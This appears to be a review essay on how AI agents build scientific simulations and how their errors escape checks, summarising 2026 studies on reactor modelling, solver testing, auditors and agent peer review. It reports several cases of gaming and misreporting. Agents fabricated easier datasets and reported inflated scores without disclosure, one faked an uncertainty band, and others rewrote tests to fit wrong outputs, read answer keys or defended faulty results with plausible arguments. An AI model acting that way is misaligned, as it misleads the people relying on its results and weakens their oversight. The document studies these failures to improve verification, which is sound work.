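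Some of this behaviour is reasonable, since ruling out the alternatives is a fair strategy in a multiple-choice test, and a biologist might distrust data that contradict well-known facts. But in most of the runs where the agent kept the old answer after a reversal, it never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with codes in ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but what they already knew often overrode it. This supports the worry about consensus better than the experiment on new hypotheses does, and it suggests hiding familiar names where possible as a practical remedy.

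In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored correctness and evidence separately in simulated rooms where one law of physics had been changed. The agents could experiment freely but weren't told there was anything to find. GPT-6 Astra identified the altered law and supported it properly in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did both. The evidence supported 97.6% of GPT-6 Astra's reports, but most described only part of the law. Claude Opus 5 also identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but none of its reports had adequate experimental support.

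Claiming too little is a much safer way to fail, because a reader can build on a modest claim that the evidence supports. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so its judgements may have been biased towards the model it was assessing. If the result holds up, though, it is evidence that unsupported claims are not a fixed property of language models. Some developers may already be training their models not to make such claims, though the resulting agents say less.

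### Human scientists make the same mistake

Physicists also defend favourite measures with bad arguments. Eulig did not test any people on the task, so the experiment can't show that agents do worse than, say, graduate students given the same six simulations.

Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased and often wrong, but they compare agents with science as a whole, in which reviewers criticise a claim and rivals try to replicate it. If different models tend to produce the same ideas, consulting more models will not provide the same correction. One of their examples shows how slowly the human system can work. In 1982, Daniel Shechtman observed a crystal pattern that the accepted theory ruled out. Bisht and colleagues say a statistical model would probably have discarded it, but many crystallographers also rejected it for several years. Shechtman persisted and won a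 Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery.

This is a good argument against letting agents both make and approve claims, but a weaker reason to treat an agent's claim differently from a student's if both then face the same scrutiny. The practical difference is that a supervisor can question one student about one mechanism, while agents can produce explanations much faster than people can test them. A check that needs one extra simulation would help with claims from either source.

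Particle physicists who already use agents tend to keep the interpretation for themselves. In *Agentic AI -- Physicist Collaboration in Experimental Particle Physics* (2026), which describes a measurement on archived collider data, agents wrote and ran the analysis code while physicists made the physics decisions. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), the agent did more, including diagnosing anomalies and designing control tests, but people made the final interpretation. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that the field underestimates agents, and reports that Claude Code completed every stage of a typical analysis, from selecting collisions to drafting the paper. It still calls for physicists to supply the insight and rigorously validate the results.

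## Whether the person in charge can see that a result is wrong

Particle physicists who validate an agent's results know what such results should look like, and Schwartz caught Claude's faked uncertainty band because he could have done the calculation himself. But agents are most useful to people who could not have built the model alone, and those people are least likely to notice that it is wrong.

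*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes a project in which the researcher in charge had trained in electrical engineering and knew some Python and C, but had never studied fluid mechanics or heat transfer and had never used MOOSE, the simulator chosen for the project.

### A newcomer's reactor model

The aim was to simulate how graphene, a layer of carbon one atom thick, grows on copper foil. Methane, hydrogen and argon flow through a furnace tube at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. Methane breaks down on the hot copper and leaves carbon behind, and hydrogen etches some of it away. The model has to combine heat, gas flow, the movement of methane through the gas and the reaction on the copper, all of which affect one another.

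In April and May 2026, the researcher tried three ways of using GPT-5.4 (later GPT-5.5) and Claude Opus 4.6. The first was to ask for the whole simulation in a single prompt. The second was to build it in six stages, starting with temperature alone and adding the surface reaction last. The third used the same stages but added four written instructions taken from published research, such as which form of the transport equation to use.

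A newcomer can't judge a result by eye, so each stage had a numerical criterion, set before work on that stage began. In Stage 5, for example, the mass balance error had to be below 1%. The researcher was supposed to confirm with an independent calculation that each criterion was met, and never to accept the agent's explanation as evidence.

The single prompt never produced a simulation that converged with either model. The newcomer understood little of the error messages, but nobody could have mistaken the output for an answer. The staged approach did produce working simulations, and the silent errors appeared in those.

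| Prompts needed | GPT, no instructions | GPT, with instructions | Claude, no instructions | Claude, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages 1–5 | 13 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Stage 6 (surface reaction) | 23 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 36 | 9 | 16 | 10 |

The instructions cut the prompts for the last stage by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude. With GPT, the researcher's working time fell by less, from about 7 hours to 4.2. Part of the saving comes from knowing the answer in advance, because the instructions gave the correct form of the equation that both models got wrong without them. One person also ran every condition and may have learned from one to the next.

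Chiang and He also found that the language models followed facts from the literature more reliably when they were worded as direct orders. When a literature summary mentioned as background that hydrogen etches the graphene, Claude left the etching out of its first model.

Both models still made silent errors when they had the instructions. Chiang and He use "false summit" for a simulation that converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics, and "silent drift" for an unchecked value that passes from stage to stage.

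### Methane that disappears without reacting

Without the instructions, GPT and Claude both left the gas density out of the equation for methane. A solver tracks methane by comparing what flows into each small region with what flows out. The correct term for the mass of methane flowing out is ∇·(ρuY), where ρ is the density of the gas, u is its velocity, Y is the share of its mass that is methane, and ∇· (divergence) means the net outflow per unit of volume. Both agents chose a MOOSE component that computes ∇·(uY) instead.

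The effect is easiest to see if nothing reacts and the methane is evenly mixed. Y is then the same everywhere and should stay that way. Because Y is constant, it comes out of both terms:

∇·(ρuY) = Y ∇·(ρu) = 0

∇·(uY) = Y ∇·u, which is positive where the gas expands

The correct term vanishes because, in steady flow, as much mass of gas leaves each region as enters it. Volume does not balance in the same way. Gas that warms from 300 K to 1273 K at constant pressure expands by a factor of 1273/300, or 4.24, so it flows out of the warming region about four times as fast as it flowed in. The faulty equation counts all that extra volume as methane leaving and lowers Y to make up for it. If nothing else acted on the methane, Y would change as

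dY/dt = −Y ∇·u

Chiang and He estimate ∇·u at about 100 per second, enough to remove a tenth of the methane in roughly a millisecond. In the simulation, diffusion and fresh gas partly replace what is lost, so the methane settles at a lower level. Near the outlet, where the gas cools and contracts, the same term wrongly adds methane.

In a fluid of constant density, ∇·u is zero and the two forms are equivalent. The component therefore works for water, or for gas at a uniform temperature, which may be why both agents chose it.

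The false loss of methane looks like a chemical reaction because it occurs in the heated zone, where the hot copper consumes real methane. In one version of the faulty model, the methane fraction dipped from 0.002500 to 0.002483 around the foil, as it would if the copper were consuming it. In another, an attempt to suppress the problem had effectively removed the flow term, and the fraction fell to about 27% of its inlet value across much of the tube. That is close to the ratio of hot to cold gas density, 24%, which hints that the heating was responsible, but a newcomer would have little reason to compare these figures.

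The real reaction is much harder to see, because the methane fraction varied by only about 0.0000002 in the corrected models. Even the small false dip was dozens of times larger, so someone looking for evidence that the reaction worked would have found the wrong model more convincing.

A simple test, switching off the surface reaction, exposes the error. The methane should then stay uniform, so any loss must come from the transport equation. After the correction, the difference between inlet and outlet in this test was below 0.01%. The test was already among the criteria for Stage 5, yet Chiang and He report the error in both Stage 5 and Stage 6, so writing down the criterion in advance did not by itself prevent the error.

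### An inlet velocity four times too high

Another of GPT's errors needed only arithmetic to find. The gas supply was 80 units of argon, 20 of hydrogen and 0.5 of methane, 100.5 in total. The unit is the standard cubic centimetre per minute, which measures the volume the gas would have at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. The speed at the inlet follows in four steps:

1. Dividing 100.5 by 60 gives 1.675 cm³ per second under standard conditions.
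2. The pressure in the tube is 0.8 torr instead of 760, so the gas takes up 950 times the volume. At 300 K instead of 273 K, it takes up another 1.10 times. The flow is then about 1,750 cm³ per second.
3. A tube 2.54 cm across has a cross-section of π × 1.27², or 5.07 cm².
4. Dividing the flow by the cross-section gives 345 cm per second, or 3.45 m/s.

GPT's Stage 3 model used an inlet speed of 14.6 m/s. Chiang and He don't say where this number came from, but 3.45 × 1273/300 is 14.6, so it is probably the speed of the gas after heating rather than when it enters the reactor.

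The Stage 3 criterion was that the gas in the middle of the tube should move at twice the inlet velocity. This tests only a ratio, so the model could pass with an inlet velocity of either 3.45 or 14.6 m/s. The criteria for Stages 4 and 5 had the same weakness. In Stage 4 the gas had to speed up in proportion to its expansion, which it would do whether it went from 3.45 to 14.6 m/s or from 14.6 to 62. In Stage 5 mass had to balance, which it can do at any flow rate, as with the carbon dioxide in the Stanford harness. The error came to light in Stage 6, 13 prompts after it entered the model. Until then the model had been simulating about 426 units of gas instead of 100.5.

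The criterion's factor of two is right for a round tube, which some early versions of the model assumed. But the study settled on a flat, two-dimensional slice. This represents flow between parallel plates, for which the factor is 1.5. Chiang and He do not mention the difference. Newcomers who write checks are limited by the same gaps in knowledge as those who read plots, and they may find a wrong check as hard to notice as a wrong model.

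In one case, the researcher caught an error by looking at the plots. GPT had left the copper foil out of a model, which made no difference until the stage that combined heat and flow. The plot for that stage showed one fast stream of gas instead of the two that should have formed around the foil. The researcher could spot this because they already knew what pattern to expect.

### A wrong result with a good explanation

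The most troubling episode involved Claude working with the instructions in place. The last stage tracks the coverage θ, the fraction of the copper that graphene covers. Carbon can settle only on bare copper, so the deposition rate must include a factor of (1 − θ), which slows deposition as the surface fills.

Claude's first version left this factor out. The copper filled up, but the methane in the gas did not change measurably. Claude explained this with the Damköhler number, which compares the speed of a reaction with the speed of the gas flow. If the number is small, the flow replaces methane faster than the reaction uses it, so the gas stays nearly uniform.

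The next version included the missing factor but had other faults. The reaction was attached to an internal surface where the simulator ignored it, one formula used a fixed methane value instead of the local one, and carbon had a molar mass of 12 kg/mol instead of 12 g/mol. Claude gave the same explanation. After another revision, an inverted density formula made the coverage reach 0.985 within half a second, about 200 times too fast. The simulation converged, θ stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was nearly perfect. Each time the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it in more detail.

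The explanation was persuasive because it is true of this reactor. The corrected models also have almost uniform methane. But a small Damköhler number does not show whether the copper should fill up in half a second or in several minutes. GPT used the same argument in two other runs, where bugs had reduced the reaction almost to zero. Because the argument fits both a reaction 200 times too fast and one that barely happens, it is not evidence that either result is correct.

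The researcher found the faults in Claude's model by going through the equations and code by hand and comparing them with published rate expressions. In one of GPT's runs, the bug showed up in a test with an unrealistically thick piece of copper, which should have made the reaction easy to see.

Chiang and He also recommend a calculation that would have raised the alarm earlier. The time needed to cover the copper is roughly the amount of carbon in a full layer divided by the rate at which it arrives. A full layer holds 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ moles per square metre. In Claude's corrected model, methane reaches the copper at 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ kg per square metre per second, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ moles, which gives

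6.3 × 10⁻⁵ ÷ 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 90 seconds

This is nearly 200 times the half-second in the faulty model. However, the reference is only a rough one. GPT's accepted models have a deposition rate about a tenth as high, which gives about 880 seconds by the same calculation, and nobody had calibrated either rate against measured growth. Chiang and He sensibly suggest an alarm only when coverage is more than ten times too fast. This would catch the error here but miss one that tripled the rate.

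### What one case can show

The newcomer did eventually find these errors, mostly with hand calculations and simple tests, which suggests that finding errors does not always take long experience. But someone had to know which calculations to do. He had already published an experimental study of such a reactor, and it is unclear from the paper how far that knowledge shaped the criteria.

The study covers one researcher and one reactor, and the researcher classified the failures without an independent reviewer. It also counts only the silent errors that somebody found. The final simulations meet all the criteria, but Chiang and He describe them as illustrations, not predictions of how fast graphene grows. The numbers might be quite different with another user or simulator, and the models have since been replaced. The case is most useful for showing in detail how an error can get past a careful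 person, while larger studies give a better idea of how often that happens.

### How many wrong results run to the end

Park and colleagues, who built the atomistic simulation system Paimon, sort errors by their effect and by whether a user would notice them. In their example, the user asks for a simulation time step of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond). A step of 1 femtosecond is a benign error, which wastes computing time but leaves the result sound. A step of 3 causes a silent error, where the result is wrong but the user wouldn't notice. A step of 10 is the most extreme mistake but the easiest to notice, so they call the error it causes loud.

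In 30 complete runs, Paimon had to calculate how fast lithium ions move through a battery electrolyte. It produced 22 clean results, 4 with benign errors, 4 with silent errors and none with loud ones. A single GPT-5 agent with the same tools and written procedures produced 17 acceptable results, 12 with silent errors and 1 with a loud error. Park and colleagues caution that they did not try to optimise the single agent. The test also covers only one property in one kind of material.

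Whether an error counted as benign or silent depended partly on whether the system warned the user. In four of Paimon's runs, the simulation was slightly too short to give a reliable answer, but the system reported the number anyway. Park and colleagues counted the error as benign in the three runs where the system also warned the user and recommended a longer run, and as silent in the fourth, where it gave no warning.

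Knowing roughly what value to expect gives little protection against wrong results. One version of the test reduced computation by supplying stored results in place of the long simulations. In one configuration, 17.8% of the runs that reached the last step failed that step but reported a value within a factor of two of the reference. Park and colleagues conclude that only inspecting the simulation script can catch silent errors. This is slightly overstated, because the coverage calculation in the reactor study checks the result using only the output and a few published constants. But the conclusion holds for errors within a factor of two, unless the user has a precise reference value.

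The largest count comes from a mechanics study, *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026), in which language models wrote simulations of moving machines from text descriptions. The 50 basic tasks ranged from a weight on a spring to simple vehicles, and each came in 20 versions with different numbers. Software compared each simulation's parts, settings and predicted motion with those of one written by an expert.

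For the eight best open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), 9.9% of the tasks failed to run to the end, and 17.1% ran but gave a wrong result. Readers can calculate the same figures for the other models from the published success rates.

| Models | Did not run to the end | Ran, but failed at least one check | Ran, but predicted the wrong motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 open-weight models, average | 31.7% | 31.2% | 24.2% |
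| Best eight open-weight models, average | 9.9% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.1% | 12.9% | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 3.6% |

The last column is the stricter measure of a silent error, because a model can fail a check on its parts or settings and still move correctly. By either measure, better language models make fewer silent and loud errors, but loud errors decline much faster. Across all the open-weight models, a failed task was about as likely to crash as to run and give a wrong result. With Claude Opus 4.8, nearly all failed tasks ran without crashing. A user who has learned from weaker models that errors cause crashes will therefore trust a stronger model too much, even though it is right more often.

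The language models in this test wrote their code once and could not react to error messages. An agent working in a loop would repair many of the crashes, but it would get no message about the other failures. Song and colleagues found that after such repairs in MOOSE, the simulator in the reactor study, about 40% of cases ran but solved the wrong physics. Some of those runs might have crashed later, because a case could count as running as soon as the solver started. Even so, their result suggests that the reactor study's findings were not just one newcomer's bad luck.

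Published success rates can also hide wrong results. Four of the six engineering benchmarks that Shi and Zhang used count a case as solved if the simulation converges. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 54 cases on those four, but 5 of 15 on FEABench, which requires a correct number. The problems differ in difficulty, so the scoring rule may not explain the whole gap. A buyer who reads "100%" in a product description should still ask what the test counted as success.

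### Reading the paper or reading the log

The person in charge often sees even less than the newcomer did. A manager or journal reviewer typically gets a finished report and perhaps some plots. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how much such a reader can detect. It studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a machine learning research task and produce a complete paper.

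In one experiment, researchers secretly gave wrong labels to 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that a method tested honestly on all of them could hardly score above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another. The logs and code showed that it had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, rather than looking at the test labels, and the finished paper did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither paper. A reader who did not know about the wrong labels would just have seen an excellent score.

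Luo and colleagues then measured how much difference access makes. They collected examples of four flaws, including training on test data and reporting only the best of several results. For each flaw, they took 200 projects, half of which had it, and asked an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the flawed ones.

With only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time, flagging 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30.0% of the sound ones. These false alarms matter a great deal where flaws are less common than in the test. If 10 papers in 100 had a flaw, the auditor would flag about 35, of which only 8 would be flawed, and someone would still have to read the logs of all 35.

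Luo and colleagues planted some of the flaws, and their study covered machine learning rather than simulation. A human expert or a newer model might also do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but mainly with access to the logs and code, because a paper can omit the evidence of a flaw. Similarly, the plots from the faulty reactor models looked normal, but the missing density and the inverted formula could be found by reading the input files and code.

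Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require logs and code for research that AI systems carry out. Chiang and He, whose study is largely a record of agents' errors, offer their input files and failure logs only on request. Even when logs are available, few managers will read hundreds of pages of an agent's work, which is one reason Taverniers and colleagues instead run every simulation through fixed physics and fidelity checks.

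### Deciding whether a flaw matters

Every simulator leaves something out, so an engineer who finds a flaw must still judge whether it would change the decision. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether recent language models can make this judgement. They used a simulator that predicts how quickly a group of computers will answer requests to a language model, and changed one of the simulator's calculations, for example by making it ignore delays on a shared network connection. The models being tested had to choose the fastest of four designs.

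The problems came in pairs. The altered simulator recommended the same design for both problems in a pair, but an unaltered version confirmed that choice for only one of them. Always following the recommendation would therefore score 50%, and choosing one design every time could score no more than that.

GPT-6 Sol scored 66% and Grok 4.7 scored 67%. Many models could name the flaw but still chose the wrong design. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol did far better, nearly matching their almost perfect scores with the unaltered simulator, although even the strongest models sometimes rejected a sound recommendation. The test concerns computer systems, and the models could read the simulator's code, which a person reviewing a finished report usually can't. But the results suggest that the newest models may notice some errors their users miss.

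## Whether agents can check their own models and each other's

Another agent may notice a wrong result that the person in charge misses. Wilke's bracket agents and Paimon already depend on such reviews. A review is useful if the reviewer writes good tests and doesn't make the same mistakes as the agent that built the model.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) compares how well language models write finite element solvers with how well they test them. Models that were good at one were often mediocre at the other.

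### Writing a solver and writing a test for it

The study used 17 programming tasks. Some are small, such as generating a triangular mesh on a disc. Others require writing most of a solver, for example to compute how a thin plate bends, a rubber-like material deforms or two bonded parts pull apart. Each task specifies the equations, the inputs and the output format, so the language model does not have to decide which physics matters. Software compares the model's program with a reference program on a fixed set of inputs.

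In a separate track, the models wrote tests for the same tasks from a short description of what each test should check. A test succeeded only if the reference program passed it and certain faulty programs, which the model had not seen, failed it. Fifteen models made five attempts at every task in both tracks, each in a single response and without running any code.

| Model | Correct solvers | Successful tests |
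|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct solvers, but only half its tests worked. GPT-6 Astra was the best tester. GPT-5.6 Luna got little more than half its solvers right but came third of the 15 in testing. Only sets of tests can earn partial credit, so the two columns' rankings are more informative than the gap between any two percentages.

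One task asked for the functions that describe how a triangular plate element bends between its nodes. Only 4 of the 75 attempts succeeded, none of them by GPT-6 Astra, yet every test it wrote for this task worked. As with the gluon formula, recognising a wrong answer was much easier than producing a right one. By contrast, Fable wrote a correct plate-bending solver in all five attempts when it had enough helper code, but none of its tests for that solver worked.

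These scores probably overstate how well the models can check work, because the task descriptions told them what to test, whereas an agent in practice has to work that out itself.

### One success in three, or three in three

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run their code, read the results and revise, using either a minimal harness called SimpleAgent or a general-purpose one called OpenHands. With SimpleAgent, success rates rose in 41 of the 102 combinations of model and task and fell in 12. With OpenHands, they rose in 31 and fell in 18. Some of the declines came from loud errors, in which the agent used up its budget and submitted nothing. Others came from silent errors, in which it submitted a wrong solver. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna had solved one structural dynamics task in all five single-response attempts, but submitted five wrong solvers with OpenHands.

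An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails occasionally on every task or regularly on a few. The researchers therefore also report Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³, the chance that all three do. They estimate both from all ten possible groups of three among the five attempts.

Suppose three of the five attempts succeed. Only two failed, so every group of three includes at least one success, and Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten possible groups has three successes, so Pass³ is 10%.

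| Successes in five attempts | Pass@3 | Pass³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 90% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Claude Opus 5 with SimpleAgent scored 96.5% on Pass@3 and 77.1% on Pass³. For GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent raised Pass@3 from 70.6% to 80.6% but left Pass³ at about 38%, so the agent succeeded on more tasks but was no more consistent.

Pass@3 is the right measure for someone who can recognise a correct solver and discard the failures. AgenticSciML works this way, keeping the candidate with the best score. Without a way to test the solvers, the 96.5% is of little use, because the user knows that at least one of the three is almost certainly correct but not which one. Picking one at random succeeds only as often as a single attempt, which for Opus 5 was 85.9% of the time. Pass³ indicates how far the user can rely on the agent to do the same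 kind of job repeatedly.

Comparing three attempts can still help a user who has no other way to check the answer. Opus 5 solved 13 of the 17 tasks every time and succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on the other four. An engineer comparing attempts at those four tasks would often have seen different answers and known that something was wrong. The comparison fails if the attempts agree on a wrong answer, as they may when the agent misreads the task in the same way each time.

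### How wrong solvers passed their own checks

The agents submitted 926 solvers as finished, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong. The share of wrong solvers ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 5 to 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In all 249 cases, the agent had checked its work in some way before submitting. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the failures of those checks into six kinds. A single run could show several kinds, so their shares add up to more than 100%.

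| Failure | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a three-dimensional solver only on a cube aligned with the axes. The solver failed on a distorted mesh. |
| The tests checked only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix and correct rigid movement as proof that its solver was right. It also failed on a distorted mesh. |
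| The expected result shared an error with the solver | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to compute the expected results. |
| The agent changed the test to fit the result | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with a calculation that matched its wrong output. |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula for permanent strain once its tests had passed. The new version gave impossible negative values. |
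| The tests were too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the displacement it expected, so an answer of zero would have passed. |

The two most common failures occurred together in 55% of the cases, and the cube shows why. A finite element program does its calculations on a standard element and then converts the results to the real element's shape. If the real element is also a cube aligned with the axes, the conversion is so simple that many errors in it have no effect. The tests on general properties are like the force balance check, which the cantilever passed despite having the wrong supports.

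An agent is least able to find an error alone when the same misreading affects both sides of a comparison, because the comparison cannot reveal it, as with the cantilever's hand calculation. More tests of the same kind would have made Kimi K3 more confident without exposing the error.

The harness could prevent some of these failures. SimpleAgent accepted a submission if the agent's last run had finished without an error, but it did not check that the submitted code matched the code the agent had tested. SimpleAgent accounted for 14 of the 15 cases in which an agent changed its code after testing. A few lines of deterministic code could prevent this by submitting only the tested version.

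Three language models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, each labelled every case, and a fourth, GPT-6 Astra, decided the 145 cases on which they did not all agree. The models had the reference program and the benchmark's verdict, which makes labelling much easier than finding an unknown error, but Hamdi and colleagues accept that some labels may be wrong. The study also analysed only wrong submissions. Agents that submitted correct solvers may have tested them just as poorly, so the shares don't show how much difference better testing would have made.

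Agents in other fields also settle for narrow checks. Hamdi and colleagues cite *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark of open research problems, in which agents took limited checks as evidence that they had met much broader requirements. The benchmark's team found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

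### A coder and a tester

These failures suggested giving the testing to a different agent. In this design, a coder writes the solver and a tester decides when it is finished. Both have the task description, but neither sees the other's conversation. The coder may run its code at most three times before it has to hand over a version. The tester receives a compiled program that it can run but not read, so it has to base its tests on the task description instead of the coder's reasoning.

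The tester keeps its tests and reruns them all on each new version of the solver. It sends the coder the names of the failed tests and comments on the likely causes, but not the tests themselves. Only the tester can submit the solver.

With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. The 85 runs cost $65.72, or about 77 cents each. With the roles reversed, the scores were 91.8% and 84.7%.

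One example of the exchange is a run in which Fable, as coder, had to compute how a sheet of rubber-like (hyperelastic) material deforms. Fable compared its first version with an exact solution for uniform stretching. The solver contained two bugs, even though the displacements agreed to within about 10⁻¹¹, which most engineers would find reassuring.

Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable then corrected an error in the tangent, the matrix the solver uses to improve each guess at the answer, and the number of failures dropped to 4. Astra's next tests included a simple one that moved the whole boundary sideways by the same amount. The interior should have moved with it, but one interior point ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative in the functions that describe how displacement varies across an element. The third version passed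 all 27 of Astra's accumulated tests, and then the benchmark.

The exact solution was an independent reference, but it covered only uniform stretching. Someone had to try unfamiliar cases to find the bugs, and an agent has little reason to do that once it treats the task as finished.

It is too early to credit the second agent with the whole improvement. Hamdi and colleagues call the experiment exploratory. They compared the pair with single responses from each model (Pass³ of 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable), but never let either model run and revise code alone. Letting Opus 5 do so raised its Pass³ from 65.9% to 77.1% without a second agent. They also designed the pair after studying failures on the same 17 tasks used to test it. A fair test would compare the pair with a single agent given the same budget on new tasks, and the researchers recommend a comparison of this kind.

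The tester's approval didn't guarantee a correct solver either, since the tester approved a wrong one in 16 of the 170 runs with the two pairings. The pairing with the weaker test-writer as its tester did better, with six wrong solvers out of 85 compared with ten for the other. That difference is too small to show much about which model should take which role, but it does suggest that a model's score for writing tests in one go is a poor guide to how useful it will be as a tester that can run them.

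### How much a second opinion adds

The coder and tester came from different companies, which may seem to make their judgements independent. Evidence from other tasks suggests that this matters less than one would hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers to a question was better, and measured how often they made the same mistakes. They express the result as the number of fully independent judges that would provide as much evidence:

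effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. Ten judges, made up of five small open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes them equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent judges.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at about 92%, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as among three of Google's models (0.40). An earlier study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, but it found that sharing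 a developer did increase the correlation.

Adding weaker models to a panel brings in different errors but also more of them. When Hossain and colleagues combined five open-weight judges with six leading ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. These judges only read text. A tester that runs a solver gets some of its evidence from the solver, so its errors may be less correlated with the coder's.

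Another way to use several agents is to have each write its own program and compare the outputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea with 27 students, who each wrote a program from the same specification for a missile-defence system. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents in three languages. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their errors had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

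Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of these groups, 68% never failed. The published totals imply that the rest averaged about 416 failures, more than a single program. In those groups, at least two programs were wrong on the same inputs, which made the majority wrong.

Comparing programs is a good defence against slips that one agent makes and another doesn't, but a weak one against an unclear request, which all the agents may misread in the same way. In the newsletter *No. 036*, Torres (2026) summarises a similar experience from a protein-design competition, where Yue Shen's team gave one of its agents the separate role of reviewer. This helped but did not guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

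### A community of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint by researchers from alphaXiv, MIT, Stanford and other institutions, describes the largest trial of agents reviewing each other. In it, 936 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks writing studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewing one another's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports how the reviewing went.

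The agents were reliable at checking claims against numbers and code. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Agents that recomputed headline findings from the saved output files reproduced every claim they tested. This is useful evidence that the numbers weren't invented but, like a mass balance check, it can't show that the program solved the right equations.

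Agents caught more by reading the code. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, and its agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answer key, another gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, an agent elsewhere audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was not statistically significant.

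Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 defective drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions mentioned the limitation. Luo and colleagues found a similar result with an auditor that had only the finished paper.

Text reviews were still useful as suggestions for what to test. A guest editor turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The reviewers' severity ratings were therefore somewhat informative, but only running the scripts could show which major criticisms were right. The journal's 1,408 reviews cost less than $53 in total, so a laboratory could easily afford many reviews, but following them up would be more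 expensive.

Agents were also poor at judging what a result meant. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. Some agents mistook faults in their own equipment for discoveries, for example by plotting thousands of error messages as a "collapse". Comparing numbers with output files can't catch such mistakes. Eulig's regime-shift check is better suited to catching them because it tests the explanation's predictions.

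Many of the agents ran on the same models (about two-thirds used Claude) and had the same blind spots. The weakness of text-only reviewing also affects the study's best-known result. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. Two Gemini models scored the rigour after reading only the papers. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results.

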